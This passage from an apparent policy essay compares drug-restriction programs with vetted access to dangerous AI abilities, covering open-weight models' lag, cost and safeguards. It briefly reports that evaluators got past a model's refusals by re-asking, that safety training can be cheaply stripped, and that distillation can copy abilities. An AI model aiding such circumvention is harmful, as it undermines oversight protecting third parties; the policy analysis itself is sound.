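They also doubt that regulators could enforce the rules. Small or foreign laboratories might develop models without regulators noticing, and harm from a model can spread across borders in a way that a drug's side effects don't. Even the FDA has trouble getting established companies to complete the follow-up studies they commit to. Five years after the 2008 drug approvals, manufacturers had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such commitments.

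These objections are weaker against vetting users than against approving models. To restrict an ability, a developer needs to know that the model has it but doesn't need to estimate every harm that could follow. Tests of some abilities have also improved since 2024. The UK government's AI Security Institute measures hacking skill with 70 short tasks and with simulated company networks that a model must break into step by step, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Developers can also see attempts to retrain models that stay on their servers.

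Carpenter and Ezell don't consider the obstacles permanent. The federal drug law of 1906 let the government remove products from sale but not block them beforehand, and the approval system took decades to develop alongside better clinical trials. They suggest starting with lighter rules and learning from them, but acknowledge that the worst harm might happen before those lessons are learned. That risk is a reason to restrict access to the most dangerous abilities tightly at first, since a developer can loosen the restrictions later.

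Another of their points applies fully to vetted access. Licensed professionals and the courts police how people use a drug once it is on sale, and AI has little oversight of either kind. An AI developer also loses a sale when it refuses a customer, while a doctor usually loses nothing by refusing a prescription. Having institutions vouch for users would put a third party between developer and customer, but a university eager for research grants is less independent of its scientists than a doctor is of a patient.

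A misused model mainly harms people other than the applicant, so the applicant's promises should count for little, and evidence from third parties, such as an employer or the owner of a target system, should count for more.

AI models also have no equivalent of a dose. A pharmacist can limit a patient to 28 days' supply and know roughly what that amount can do. The number of requests to a model is a less reliable guide to harm, because one answer might be enough to cause it and a million requests might be routine work. Volume limits still help spot unusual behavior, but people adapt to them. Shah and colleagues recall that when American banks had to report transactions above $10,000, customers began splitting them into smaller ones, until the law made that a crime too.

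The REMS timetable, which requires a first assessment within 18 months, is also far too slow for AI. OpenAI began its cyber program in February 2026, so its first assessment would be due in August 2027. By November 2026 it had released three successive cyber models. A report every three months would be closer to how fast the product changes.

### Open-weight substitutes

If a developer turns an attacker away, the attacker may be able to download a similar model. Estimates of how soon this becomes possible vary with the ability and with who is measuring.

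AISI found in mid-2026 that the leading open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which used different tests and a newer Chinese model, GLM-5.3, puts the gap at the upper end of AISI's mid-2026 range. Epoch AI, which also published Barry's analysis, reports in *Open-weight models* that the gap across general abilities has averaged four months since January 2026.

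*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a shorter lag for the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. When its Chinese developer, Moonshot, published the parameters on November 4, the model matched a score that a closed model had reached 64 days before. No open-weight model had passed it by December 3, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind at release.

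Public tests may overstate open models' abilities because their developers can prepare for the tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, also judged GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that did best at hacking in AISI's tests, to be significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Roughly half a year seems a fair working estimate of how far open models lag in hacking.

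The substitutes are also cheap and have weak safeguards. AISI paid about $85 for a long simulated attack with Claude Opus 4.5. It estimated the cost at $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model got less far and occasionally refused a task, but AISI got around the refusals by asking again. Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 turned newly published repairs for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the repairs reached users, for about $1,000 each.

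Downloading a model is easier than running it. Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed, far too much for a consumer graphics card, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. An organized criminal group could rent the hardware. A lone amateur might have to wait longer, until a comparable model runs on consumer hardware, although Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to do so caught up with the frontier within a year.

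The developer of an open-weight model can still limit what the model learns. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, The Next Web reported in October 2026. Stripping out a model's safety training, which Toh and Jain say can cost as little as a few hundred dollars, removes its refusals but doesn't restore knowledge it never learned. However, Kimi K3.1 Pro still scored far higher than the previous Kimi model, which got only 33 percent. The new model evidently got most of its hacking skill from general programming ability, which a developer can't remove without ruining the product.

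Distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, may also shorten the lag. American security agencies have accused Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a Chinese opinion column from DoNews, describes how Chinese releases went quiet for about two months after Anthropic strengthened its defenses. Many people took this as proof that the Chinese companies depended on copying, but then Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. Distillation may have helped these companies, but the episode hardly shows that they need it.

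For vetted access, the main danger is that someone uses an approved account to copy the model's abilities. Shah and colleagues think a model's refusals may make its dangerous abilities in particular harder to copy. The upper tiers remove many of those refusals, so they would be the best source for anyone trying to copy those abilities. This strengthens the case for retaining logs and limiting unusual volumes of use, even for trusted customers.

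### Whether a delay is enough

In the starting illustration, the gate stopped nine malicious users. If six of them could do the same work with an open-weight model, the gate would have prevented misuse by only three, with about 167 wrongful refusals for each. Similarly, many people turned to heroin when OxyContin became harder to misuse. But heroin was already on sale, whereas the open-weight equivalent of a new AI model usually arrives months later.

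AISI calls this interval preparation time for defenders. In cybersecurity it can have lasting value, because an installed patch also protects users against later models that could find the same flaw. But someone has to make and install the patches, and Anthropic's Glasswing partners found flaws faster than anyone could fix them. After a wave of serious disclosures in October 2026, Lambert described more people and money going into patching (*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, 2026). He took reports of strain among cyber responders as a sign that the system was working.

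A delay before open-weight models catch up is less useful in biology than in software security, because nobody can patch the human body within six months. It helps more if governments use the time to improve outbreak detection or require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders. Both measures would still help after an open-weight model caught up.

Open models can help defenders too, as GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can prevent many more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both points support giving defenders early access to the best closed models, but not keeping access restricted after attackers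 can get the same ability elsewhere, when the restrictions mostly inconvenience people who obey the rules.

### Five rules for an access program

Every restriction should have an end date. The FDA ended the CAR-T program once doctors had enough experience, but isotretinoin's lockout remained for more than three years after advisers voted against it. An AI developer could set each tier to expire after six months unless the developer published a reason to renew it. The developer should also review a tier early if an open-weight model passes the same tests. For the most dangerous biological abilities, the developer should have to decide at the end date whether to open access, rather than letting it open automatically, because defenses against them take longer to build.

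Developers should publish outcomes at least every quarter. The fentanyl program ran for years before its manufacturers reported how many patients lacked the required tolerance. A useful report would give the numbers of applicants, approvals, refusals, successful appeals and expulsions, along with waiting times and confirmed cases of misuse. To estimate how many impostors get through, a developer could hire testers to apply under false identities. It could also review a random sample of refusals a second time to estimate how many were mistakes. When qualified applicants have to wait anyway, the developer could admit them in random order and measure how much access helps defenders by comparing those who have it with those still waiting.

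AI developers should test a new verification system before shutting down the old one. The clozapine and isotretinoin registries both failed in late 2021 after a change of contractor. Developers should run the old and new systems side by side for a while and, if the new one fails, let existing users keep their access for a fixed period. Extending access this way is less risky than it is with a drug, since the developer can still read the logs and cut off a suspicious account.

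Refused applicants should get a reason and an appeal to a person who did not make the first decision. Fixed criteria can be wrong, as clozapine's old cut-offs were for many Black patients. Letting people reapply, as Anthropic does, helps those who left out a document but not those whom a reviewer misjudged. Suppose appeals admitted half of the 500 legitimate users refused in the starting illustration, plus one more malicious user. The appeals would do more good than harm unless that malicious user did more than 250 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. An appeal is probably worthwhile for most cyber work, but it might need to be much stricter for the most dangerous biology.

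Finally, developers shouldn't be able to use a safety rule to shut out rivals. Drug companies seem to have largely stopped refusing to supply samples only after Congress set deadlines and large penalties. A developer that sells a security product built on its restricted model should accept applications from makers of competing products on the same terms and decide them by a fixed date. An outside reviewer should handle those applications, because otherwise the developer's own staff would be judging a competitor. The reviewer would still need the power to refuse a firm that might pass the model on.
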